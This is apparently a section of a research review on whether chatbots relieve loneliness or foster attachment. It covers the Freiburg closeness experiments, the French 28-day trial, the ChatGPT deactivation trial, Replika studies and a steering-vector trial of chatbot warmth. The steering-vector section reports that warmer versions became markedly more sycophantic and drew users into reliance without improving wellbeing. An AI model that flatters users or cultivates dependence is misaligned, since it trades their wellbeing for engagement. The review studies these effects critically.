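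A chatbot can produce a long, sympathetic reply in seconds, so slow typing is not a problem for it. The difference between text and voice might also be smaller if the experiment were repeated with today's teenagers, who are used to messaging. Text can provide some of the benefits of human company. In UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students who texted a randomly paired peer for two weeks became less lonely, while those who texted a chatbot did not.

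The main difficulty in applying this experiment to voice chatbots is that every girl heard her own mother. No group phoned a kind stranger, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a warm tone from that of a familiar person. A synthetic voice could have a warm tone from the first day, but it would take time to become familiar. Researchers could test whether it has a similar effect by giving stressed people the same chatbot replies as text, in a new voice, or in a voice they had used for months, and measuring both hormones.

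### Closeness to partners who never read the answers

The most careful comparison of human and AI partners measured feelings instead of physiology. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) recruited 492 students in Germany for two linked online experiments, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They used the Fast Friends Procedure, in which two strangers take turns answering personal questions. Each participant answered eight questions and read a partner's answer to each. The questions were either small talk or more intimate "deep talk", such as a question about the participant's most treasured memory.

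The partners' answers were all written in advance. Six students in a laboratory wrote some of them, and Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the rest after the researchers asked it to invent six students and answer as them. Short delays made the exchange seem live. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning greater closeness.

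In the first experiment, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human.

| Type of conversation | Closeness after human answers | Closeness after AI answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 | p = 0.028 |
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 | p = 0.091 |

The AI's advantage in deep talk surprised the researchers, who had predicted that humans would do better, especially on emotional subjects. They think the AI did well because it disclosed more about itself. On a measure that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life, its deep-talk answers scored 38.0, compared with 32.3 for the human answers. People also felt closer to partners who disclosed more, although the correlation was modest (0.24).

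This explanation makes sense, because confiding in a stranger is risky for a person but not for an invented student. The human writers had also believed that someone in the same room would read their answers. But there were only six sets of answers from each source, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how fluent or interesting they were. The human writers also weren't trying to make friends with the participants and couldn't respond to what the participants wrote.

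### What the AI label changed

The second experiment tested the effect of the label in deep talk. It combined participants from the first experiment with 170 new ones, who were told that their partner was an AI, although some of them were actually reading the human answers. Average closeness afterwards was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label (p = 0.028). People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198.

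Closeness still grew with the AI label, by 1.03 points over the conversation, compared with 1.21 points with the human label. Subtracting this growth from the final scores gives approximate starting levels:

human label: 4.17 − 1.21 = 2.96

AI label: 3.72 − 1.03 = 2.69

More than half of the final gap of 0.45 already existed before the deep talk began, when participants knew little more than their partner's name, age, home and subject of study. The label seems to have made people cooler towards their partner at the start and to have slowed the growth of closeness only a little. Kleinert and colleagues analysed the final scores because they regarded the initial attitude as part of the label's effect. That is reasonable, but the initial attitude and the slower growth in closeness could have different consequences for someone who keeps using a chatbot.

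The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The averages fit this claim. They imply that people told they were talking to an AI felt about equally close after AI and human answers, at roughly 3.7. However, the direct test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was not significant (p = 0.155). There is stronger evidence that the AI label reduced closeness overall.

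The experiments also did not establish that closeness affected behaviour. Participants played a game in which they could trust their partner with real money, but nearly half handed over the maximum, so the researchers did not analyse the results.

### Belief as a condition of bonding

The Freiburg results suggest that people can feel closer to a chat partner without believing it is human. It may still matter that they believe something is responding to them. Participants given the AI label thought that something was exchanging answers with them, and no group knew that the answers had been written in advance. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) point out in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* that people also feel connected to celebrities and fictional characters, who can't respond. A group that read the same answers in a short story would show how much of the closeness depended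 on an apparent exchange.

*Attitudes towards AI counseling* reports a similar effect among 55 people who chatted with a support chatbot that they thought was a person. When they learned that it was an AI, their average rating of its support fell from 7.12 to 6.61, close to the 6.34 from people who had known all along. Most of their approval remained, and some of the drop may have been annoyance at the deception.

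It is less clear whether the body's responses depend on belief in the same way. People responded less to eye contact with the robot NAO when they thought it couldn't see them. *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions* summarises an experiment by Kothgassner and colleagues in which 56 students faced a stressful task after receiving support from a real person, a virtual figure they took for a person, a computer-controlled figure or nobody. Heart rate increased in the students who had support from the computer or from nobody. But it did not differ significantly between the two groups with virtual figures, the comparison that isolates belief, so the experiment does not establish that support works only when people think it comes from a human.

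Closeness after 15 minutes also falls far short of attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They judged the studies by the classic signs of attachment, such as turning to the other for comfort and missing them. The studies showed that people could form meaningful connections with these systems, but did not establish attachment. The review was not exhaustive, and the original records of its literature search had been lost.

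People who use a companion chatbot for months normally know that it is software, and many chose it because they want that kind of company. A law requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI might therefore make new users more reserved but have little effect on established ones. The Freiburg experiments can't test this, because each participant had only one conversation. Researchers would need to follow new users for several months to see whether their initial reserve towards an AI lasts.

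## The French trial and other tests of chatbots against loneliness

Loneliness is the unpleasant gap between the companionship people have and the companionship they want. Companies increasingly promote chatbots as a remedy, and researchers have tested this in trials lasting from a single conversation to four weeks. Chatbots relieved loneliness in some trials and made no clear difference in others, and in the largest trial the people who talked to them became lonelier. These trials used questionnaires instead of bodily measures such as heart rate variability, and they don't establish whether users formed a bond. But they help show whether users end up worse off, which is part of the fourth step to exploitation.

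### A month of daily conversations in France

The largest trial took place in early 2026. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked French adults to talk to an AI about something personal at least once a day for 28 days, using any generative tool they liked. A control group continued their usual habits, including any existing use of AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that there were 12,365 participants, half in each group.

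Everyone answered the same survey at the start and about four weeks later. Fréget and colleagues' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) lists the questions. People reported how often they lacked companionship, felt left out and felt isolated, and rated their loneliness and life satisfaction from 0 to 10. They also reported how happy and how depressed they had felt the day before, and how many lunches and dinners they had eaten alone that week.

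The request led people to use AI substantially more for emotional and social purposes. Those who received it became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov adds that they spent less time in person with friends and family, though they rated their AI conversations as enjoyable.

Fréget and colleagues had written down opposing predictions in advance. Talking to an AI might help people sort out their feelings or encourage rumination, which means going over problems without resolving them. It might also help people get on with friends and family or replace some of that contact. The results fit the two pessimistic predictions. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. This is a guess,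 because the researchers never saw the conversations.

Another possible cause is the task itself. The control group had no daily exercise, and people who think about their personal concerns every day for a month might feel worse whether they type to a chatbot or write in a notebook. The extra dinners eaten alone are harder to explain this way because they are events, not feelings. But they were also self-reported, and someone who has been thinking about loneliness may remember solitary meals more readily. A third group that kept a private diary would have helped separate the effect of the AI from the effect of daily reflection.

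### Effect size, compliance and drop-out

The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and in a trial this large a statistically significant effect can be tiny. Fréget and colleagues planned for 4,000 people in each group to finish, and calculated the smallest effect they could reliably detect:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(1/4,000 + 1/4,000) ≈ 0.06 standard deviations

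The 2.8 reflects the usual significance threshold and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.06 means that a random person from the AI group would be lonelier than a random person from the control group about 52 times in 100, instead of 50. The real effects may be much larger. An effect of 0.06 would matter more to a health ministry than to any one user, since hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

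Participants kept their own count of the days on which they had a personal conversation with an AI, and reported it at the end. The planned analysis compares everyone who received the request with everyone who did not, whether or not they complied. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, but it dilutes the effect of the conversations if many people ignored the request. A simple correction is:

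effect of chatting = effect of the request ÷ increase in the share of people chatting

Suppose the request raised average loneliness by 0.06 standard deviations and persuaded an extra 50 people in 100 to chat daily. The effect on those people would be 0.06 divided by 0.5, or 0.12 standard deviations. The correction assumes that the request affected people only through chatting, which would be wrong if the daily reflection also affected their mood.

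Fréget and colleagues assumed that a fifth of participants would drop out. In a pilot with 1,000 people, drop-out did not differ between the groups. But even a modest difference could distort a small effect, for example if people who were enjoying their conversations lost interest in the second survey. They therefore planned to repeat the analysis after removing extreme scores from the group with more finishers, to see how much unequal drop-out could have changed the result.

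### Asking people to chat and letting them choose

The French trial is most informative about people who had daily personal conversations with an AI only because they were asked to. Someone who already confided in a chatbot every evening would have done so in either group. The results are therefore a better guide to what happens when a company nudges ordinary users towards emotional conversations than when a lonely person seeks out a companion app.

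In a survey from January 2026, the French research centre CRÉDOC (2026) found that 23 per cent of people under 40 had an AI as a psychological support, friend or lover. Such relationships were more common among people who were in distress or felt lonely. These users might gain more than the participants in the French trial because they have more loneliness to relieve. But they might also have fewer other relationships to fall back on if the chatbot takes up their time.

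Choice also affects how people experience the conversation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of the choice, for five minutes of texting. Among the 944 people analysed, those who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation more highly than people who talked to a stranger. Those who had chosen a human but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who talked to a stranger, but mostly rated the conversation no more highly. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received them.

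This suggests the French trial could underestimate what willing users get from a conversation. But the French participants also enjoyed their conversations, and enjoying a conversation is not the same as becoming less lonely.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). This group also had more in-person contact, but their general well-being did not improve significantly.

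These people had chosen to use AI, but few used it as a companion. About 84 per cent used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. During the two weeks, some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact simply by being useful, even if users form no bond that its operator could exploit.

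The result is weaker evidence than random assignment would normally provide. In the two-week group, 86 per cent completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent in the one-day group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed. Among those who finished, 81 per cent of the two-week group and 92 per cent of the one-day group had fully complied. Everyone knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for compliance, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. Two weeks after returning to AI, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. But by then account data showed no significant difference between the groups in ChatGPT use, so it is unclear what sustained the effect.

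### Relief after a conversation and over a week

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that chatbots help. In one experiment, people rated their loneliness before and after a single session. They talked to an AI companion, a chatbot they believed was human, or another person, or they watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Loneliness fell about as much after talking to the AI companion as after talking to a person, and more than after watching videos. People also underestimated how much the companion would help.

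A second experiment, which De Freitas describes in an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, lasted a week. About 1,100 people rated their loneliness each day on a scale of one to 100, and one group talked daily to a companion that the researchers had built. Those who used the companion reported an average drop of 16 points. This is a substantial change, and it is more convincing than a simple before-and-after result because the experiment included a group without the companion.

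It is less clear how long the relief lasted. The 2024 abstract of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* states that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but the abstract of the version published in 2026 describes "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The later claim is much narrower, because someone could feel less lonely after talking to a chatbot every evening and still be just as lonely by the following afternoon.

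De Freitas and colleagues also investigated why the conversations helped. They compared an empathetic companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simpler chatbot that could perform only basic tasks. Feeling heard explained more of the reduction in loneliness than how well the chatbot handled the conversation did. In another experiment they measured loneliness only after the conversation, in case asking twice had prompted people to report an improvement, and the companion still helped. They found that neither distraction nor talking about oneself was enough to explain the benefit. According to Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a business school's summary of a talk by De Freitas, the companion used the older model GPT-3 and had a memory of 40 messages. Current systems might provide more relief.

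Some longer studies have also had positive results. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a randomised study of 120 severely lonely students. One group used the companion app Replika according to a detailed plan that included sharing their feelings, completing psychological assessments and getting help with their studies. Their loneliness fell, but any part of the plan could have helped, including the academic support. The students were also much lonelier than most adults, so they had more room to improve.

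Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but describes no comparison group. People who join a programme when they are especially lonely often feel somewhat better later anyway, so the chatbot may not account for all of the improvement.

### Comparisons with a peer, a journal and word games

In the University of British Columbia trial, 296 first-semester students texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day for two weeks. UBC Psychology reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than the journal did. Chatting with Sam still generally made students feel good at the time, according to Freeland Fisher's blog post about the research, *The human advantage we’re not leveraging*.

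The human partners had several advantages. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* notes that the paired students first met in person. They were also new to the same university and could become friends. Freeland Fisher reports that 33 per cent kept in touch with their partner after the trial, while 14 per cent kept chatting with Sam. Some of the benefit may have come from the prospect of a real friendship, and texting an anonymous stranger might have helped less. According to UBC Psychology, the researchers caution that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

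*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which 183 people used Replika or played word games for 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health. Word games are a good comparison because they also give people something to do on a screen every day. But the trial was small, with about 91 people in each group. The smallest effect it could reliably detect, by the formula used for the French trial, was about 0.41 standard deviations, nearly seven times the French figure. Adjusting for initial loneliness would lower this threshold, but the trial could still easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

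*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and one of three conversation types (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The nine combinations made no significant difference to loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, regardless of their assigned combination.

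The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT made people more or less lonely. It tested only whether some ways of using ChatGPT were better than others.

The topic of conversation did affect whom people wanted to talk to. Shi and colleagues analysed the same trial and found that the proportion who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent over the month, while the proportion who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent (people could choose both). The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the group assigned to personal conversations, but barely changed in the group that discussed non-personal subjects.

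However, 31.6 per cent of the personal group already favoured AI before they started, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. If each group had about 330 people, chance would produce a gap that wide only about once in a thousand trials. Shi and colleagues adjusted for these initial preferences, but it would help to know whether people had learned their assigned topic before stating them. Their five-minute experiments showed a similar shift. Afterwards, 70 per cent of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose one over a stranger next time, compared with 46 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger.

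In the third step to exploitation, a bond changes what someone does. A change in stated preference is only a small part of that step. The researchers did not measure whether people confided less in their friends, and someone can prefer a convenient service without being attached to it.

### Why the trials disagree

The table summarises the main randomised trials.

| Trial | People | Chatbot or change in AI use | Comparison | Duration | Effect on loneliness |
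|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | online participants | AI companion | person, videos or doing nothing | one session | fell about as much as with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, longer study | about 1,100 | purpose-built companion | no companion | 7 days | fell after use |
| UBC Psychology | 296 students | supportive chatbot | peer or journal | 2 weeks | no better than a journal; fell with a peer |
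| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 183 | Replika | word games | 21 days | no significant overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | ChatGPT | other ways of using ChatGPT | 28 days | no significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | daily personal chats with any AI tool | usual behaviour | 28 days | rose |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | two weeks without AI | one day without AI | 2 weeks | fell without AI |

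Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measured loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues detected relief soon after a conversation, while participants in the French survey reported how they felt after a month. Both results can be true. Loneliness pushes people to do something about it. If a chat relieves the feeling, a man may not bother to phone his sister that evening, and after a month of such evenings he may have seen less of her and be lonelier. This would fit the increase in dinners eaten alone, but nobody has yet tested it directly. Researchers would need to measure loneliness before and after each conversation, record whom people contacted afterwards, and follow them for several months.

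How helpful a chatbot looks also depends on what it is compared with. It looks helpful compared with doing nothing for fifteen minutes, but disappointing compared with contact with a fellow student who might become a friend. Both comparisons are fair, but they test different things. Doing nothing may be the realistic alternative for a housebound person with nobody to call, but it isn't for most first-year students.

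The products also differed. De Freitas and colleagues built a companion to make people feel heard, while the French participants could use any general-purpose assistant and had no set programme to follow. A well-designed companion might have helped them more. But product design can't be the whole explanation, because UBC's chatbot also listened, validated feelings and checked in, and did no better than a journal.

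Finally, the trials used measures of loneliness that capture different things. A rating out of 100 just after a conversation reflects a passing feeling and may partly reflect a better mood. The UCLA Loneliness Scale, which UBC used in full and the French researchers used in a three-question version, covers broader experiences such as lacking companionship. Eating dinner alone is different again, since a person can do it happily. The French result is more worrying than a change in just one of these measures would be, because feelings and behaviour worsened together.

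### Why heavy use does not prove harm

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who used ChatGPT more were worse off at the end. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, and lonely people have more reason to keep talking, so this result doesn't show that heavy use harmed them.

Invented figures show how misleading this can be. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are very lonely and score 60 on a loneliness scale, while the other 800 score 40. A chatbot arrives, and 120 of the very lonely people become heavy users, along with 80 of the others. Suppose also that heavy use helps everyone who tries it, lowering their score by 3 points. The average scores are then:

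heavy users: (120 × 57 + 80 × 37) / 200 = 49

everyone else: (80 × 60 + 720 × 40) / 800 = 42

The heavy users are 7 points lonelier than everyone else, although the chatbot has helped every one of them.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people who were equally lonely at the start. But loneliness also changes during a study. If a participant's relationship ends in the second week, she may talk to the chatbot more in the third and be lonelier in the fourth, which her starting score would not have predicted. So the correlation doesn't show whether heavy use is harmful. To find out, researchers could randomly assign some users to a low daily limit and others to a high one.

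Following people over time helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a survey of 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, with four rounds over 12 months. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots for advice, conversation or companionship, and how emotionally isolated they felt. The link seemed to run both ways, with isolation predicting later chatbot use and vice versa. This is better evidence than a one-off survey, but an event such as a bereavement could still produce the same pattern, by first leading someone to a chatbot and then, as visitors stop coming, leaving them more isolated. Fewer than half of the participants (979) completed all four rounds.

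*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found an even less direct link among users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users, and 439 of them answered again about 12 months later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their later well-being (p = 0.509), after the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use. However, intensive users tended to remain so, and people who used chatbots more at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

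Zhang and colleagues interpret this as consistent with chatbots displacing human company. But they measured current use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. Someone who becomes depressed may stop seeing friends and then spend more time on Character.AI.

The ChatGPT deactivation trial partly tests the idea that more use means more harm. If every extra hour made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern (p = 0.965). The effect of stopping was larger in people who had held an account for longer, perhaps because AI had become part of more of their daily routines. Participants estimated their own daily use, which people often do badly. Few of them used ChatGPT for company, so the results might be different among Character.AI or Replika users.

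## A trial of chatbots tuned to seek a relationship

Most of the loneliness trials compared using a chatbot with doing something else, so they can't show which chatbot features make people attached. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested one feature in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by giving British adults versions of the same chatbot that differed in how much it behaved like a friend. Over four weeks, people with the warmer versions came to enjoy them less, but became sadder when the conversations ended and more interested in AI companionship. The extra warmth did not improve their wellbeing.

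### Setting warmth like a dose

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer changes the numbers, and the last one produces a probability for each possible next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer pushes the model's replies towards a trait such as warmth.

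The simplest way to find a steering vector is to run the model on pairs of replies to the same question, one warm and one cold, and average the differences in its activations:

v = average of (activations for the warm reply − activations for the cold reply)

The software then adds v while the model is writing, multiplied by a strength λ (lambda):

new activations = original activations + λ × v

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose two warm replies produce activations of (3, 1) and (5, 2), and the matching cold replies produce (1, 2) and (1, 3). The differences are (2, −1) and (4, −1), and their average, v, is (3, −1). If a new message produces activations of (2, 4), adding λv changes them to (3.5, 3.5) at λ = 0.5, (5, 3) at λ = 1 and (−1, 5) at λ = −1. At λ = 0 the model is unchanged.

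Averaging doesn't always work well. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, found that a model steered this way could still write replies that contradicted the trait. Their alternative starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts it according to how it changes the probability of whole replies. Kirk and colleagues used this method with about 16,000 pairs of warm and cold replies written by AI models. For each pair, training adjusts the vector to raise this score:

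score = d × β × [log(P′(warm) / P(warm)) − log(P′(cold) / P(cold))]

P is the original model's probability of writing a reply, and P′ is the probability after steering. β, which the researchers set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model departs from the original. The software picks d at random. It adds the vector when d is 1 and subtracts it when d is −1. If adding the vector doubles the probability of the warm reply and halves that of the cold one, the score is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14. When d is −1, the score rises if subtracting the vector makes the cold reply more likely, so the same vector can increase or decrease warmth.

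A written instruction to be friendly would be simpler, but users can override it. When the researchers simulated users asking for a different style, warmth scores shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale for instructed models and by less than 0.25 for the steered model. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological steering of large language models*, also found that steering vectors give roughly linear control over personality traits, which supports treating steering strength as a dose. But their vectors changed how traits relate to each other in ways that did not match human personality.

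Increasing warmth with Kirk's vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy scores rose from 37 per cent at λ = −1.5 to 89 per cent at λ = 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of λ. People given a warmer version therefore also got a more sycophantic one, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

### Four weeks with one of five versions

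The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. In the main trial, the researchers recruited a sample of 2,028 adults that matched the UK population in age, gender and race, and randomly assigned each person to a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At the warm end of this range, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and described experiences it couldn't have had, while at the cold end it was formal and impersonal.

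The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal subjects or British politics, using a chatbot with or without a memory of earlier conversations. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, for £12 an hour. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the final session.

In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered another survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the two are weaker than comparisons within them.

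Participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and answered questions about attachment each Friday. The main question measured what the researchers call separation distress, by asking how far participants agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over. The researchers took no bodily measurements, so the trial can't show whether warmth acts through the physiology of bonding. It is more relevant to the third step to exploitation, in which a bond changes what people do.

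The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones. The two health measures are in standard deviations, and all other outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers adjusted the p values for the number of tests.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | p |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | < 0.001 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | < 0.001 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | 0.83 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | < 0.001 |
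| Feeling understood | +10.3 | < 0.001 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 | 0.042 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | 0.040 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | < 0.001 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | < 0.001 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Social health | +0.04 | 0.34 |

These comparisons leave out the unmodified model (λ = 0), so some of each difference may come from the cold versions putting people off rather than the warm ones drawing them in.

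### The peak at moderate warmth

Engagement ratings, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel with robots that look almost human. A chatbot that gushes or claims to have had a childhood may cause similar discomfort. Garbled writing is a less likely explanation for the drop, because 297 people in a preliminary study found the warmer versions about as coherent as the others.

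The most appealing strength could be somewhat above or below 0.5, because the researchers tested only five strengths and fitted a smooth curve through them. It could also differ for another model, or for people who already want an AI companion.

To place commercial chatbots on this scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Warmth rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28. If the curve applies to those models, making them somewhat warmer would have increased attachment.

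### Enjoyment and separation distress

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from the cold versions' rising ratings.

Separation distress rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all versions, and by 0.61 points a week more for each unit of λ (p = 0.045). The average λ was 0.75 in the warm groups and −0.75 in the cold ones, so the difference between them grew by:

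0.61 × 1.5 ≈ 0.9 points a week

This is a small change on a 100-point scale, and most of the overall rise came in the last week. For the first three weeks, participants knew that the conversations would resume on Monday. In the fourth week, they were about to lose the chatbot, so the same question was about a different event. The result is better evidence that people were sorry to lose the chatbot than that their attachment grew steadily.

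People's ratings of how understood they felt fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer versions of the chatbot. But over the month, people with warm versions still felt more understood than people with cold ones.

Using a warm version for four weeks increased people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship, but a single session had no significant effect a month later. The subject of conversation had at least as large an effect as warmth. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised this likelihood by 7.5 points and reliance on the chatbot by 8.6 points. The effect on reliance was about three times that of warmth. The difference in reliance between personal and political conversations grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. People may therefore come to confide in a chatbot that isn't particularly friendly, simply because they get used to telling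 it things. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants earned nothing extra for the time they spent saying goodbye. In the four-week trial, 44 per cent said goodbye, and the odds were twice as high as after a single session. However, the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.39), partly because many people with the coldest version also said goodbye. Some may have done so out of politeness, so the choice is weaker evidence than the questionnaires that warmth caused attachment.

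### A brief lift in mood

People felt slightly better, by 2.5 points, after talking to a warm version than after a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a substantial average benefit or harm is unlikely. This result applies to ordinary adults who chat for ten minutes a day, and we can't infer from it how warmth affects a lonely person who talks to a companion for hours.

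Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.033). This is about the smallest effect the French trial was designed to detect. Compared with people who had only one session, emotional health was about the same in the personal group and better in the politics group, so the difference may not mean that the personal conversations did harm.

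Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that people could have spent the time they gave to personal conversations on something better for them. But this relies on comparing the two trials, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. The paper also gives the benefit of political conversations as 0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.25. At least one of these figures is probably wrong, because an interval of this kind should be centred on the estimate.

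### Wanting and liking

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure a reward gives, and wanting, the pull to have it again. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that the brain handles the two separately. Rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in key reward areas stopped seeking food, but still showed normal signs of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths.

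According to their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people overreact to cues associated with the drug. They then want the drug more, even if they like it no more than before. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable. Brain imaging suggests that something similar may happen in some people with gambling and other behavioural addictions.

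To look for such a gap in individuals, Kirk and colleagues calculated whether each participant's liking and separation distress had risen or fallen over the month. In 23 per cent, liking fell while separation distress rose, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. They expressed the effect of warmth as a number needed to harm, meaning how many people would have to use a warm version for one more to show the pattern:

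number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with a warm version − risk with a cold version)

The number needed to harm was 23, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25 per cent of people showed the pattern with a warm version and 21 per cent with a cold one. When the researchers compared warm, personal conversations with cold, political ones, the number needed to harm was 11, which implies roughly 27 and 18 per cent. Nearly a fifth of people who discussed politics with a cold chatbot therefore showed "dependency", which suggests that the label covers much that isn't worrying.

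One reason is that the classification considered only the direction of each trend, so it would include someone who found the chatbot slightly duller in the fourth week and was slightly sorrier to lose it.

Sadness at parting is also not quite what Robinson and Berridge mean by wanting. They distinguish the pull of a reward from the distress of being without it, and argue that people can relapse long after withdrawal has ended. Separation distress is closer to withdrawal, which Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) define in *How AI Companionship Develops* as unpleasant feelings when an activity stops or suddenly decreases.

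The question about future companionship comes closer to measuring wanting, but people may plan to use something again because they found it useful. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that experience of AI support changes people's beliefs about how well it can comfort them, which makes them more likely to choose it again. Using AI for support could therefore lead people to use it more, even if they don't crave it.

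A growing gap between wanting and liking can also be healthy. In a good marriage, the early excitement fades while attachment deepens. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their participants felt less understood over time and gained no lasting benefit, unlike people in a maturing relationship. This is reason for concern, but it doesn't establish dependence, because the researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot and didn't test whether they would keep using it when that meant a real sacrifice, or struggle to stop. The researchers think their results better fit a milder problem, in which chatting takes time from healthier activities.

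### Companions as exaggerated targets for attachment and care

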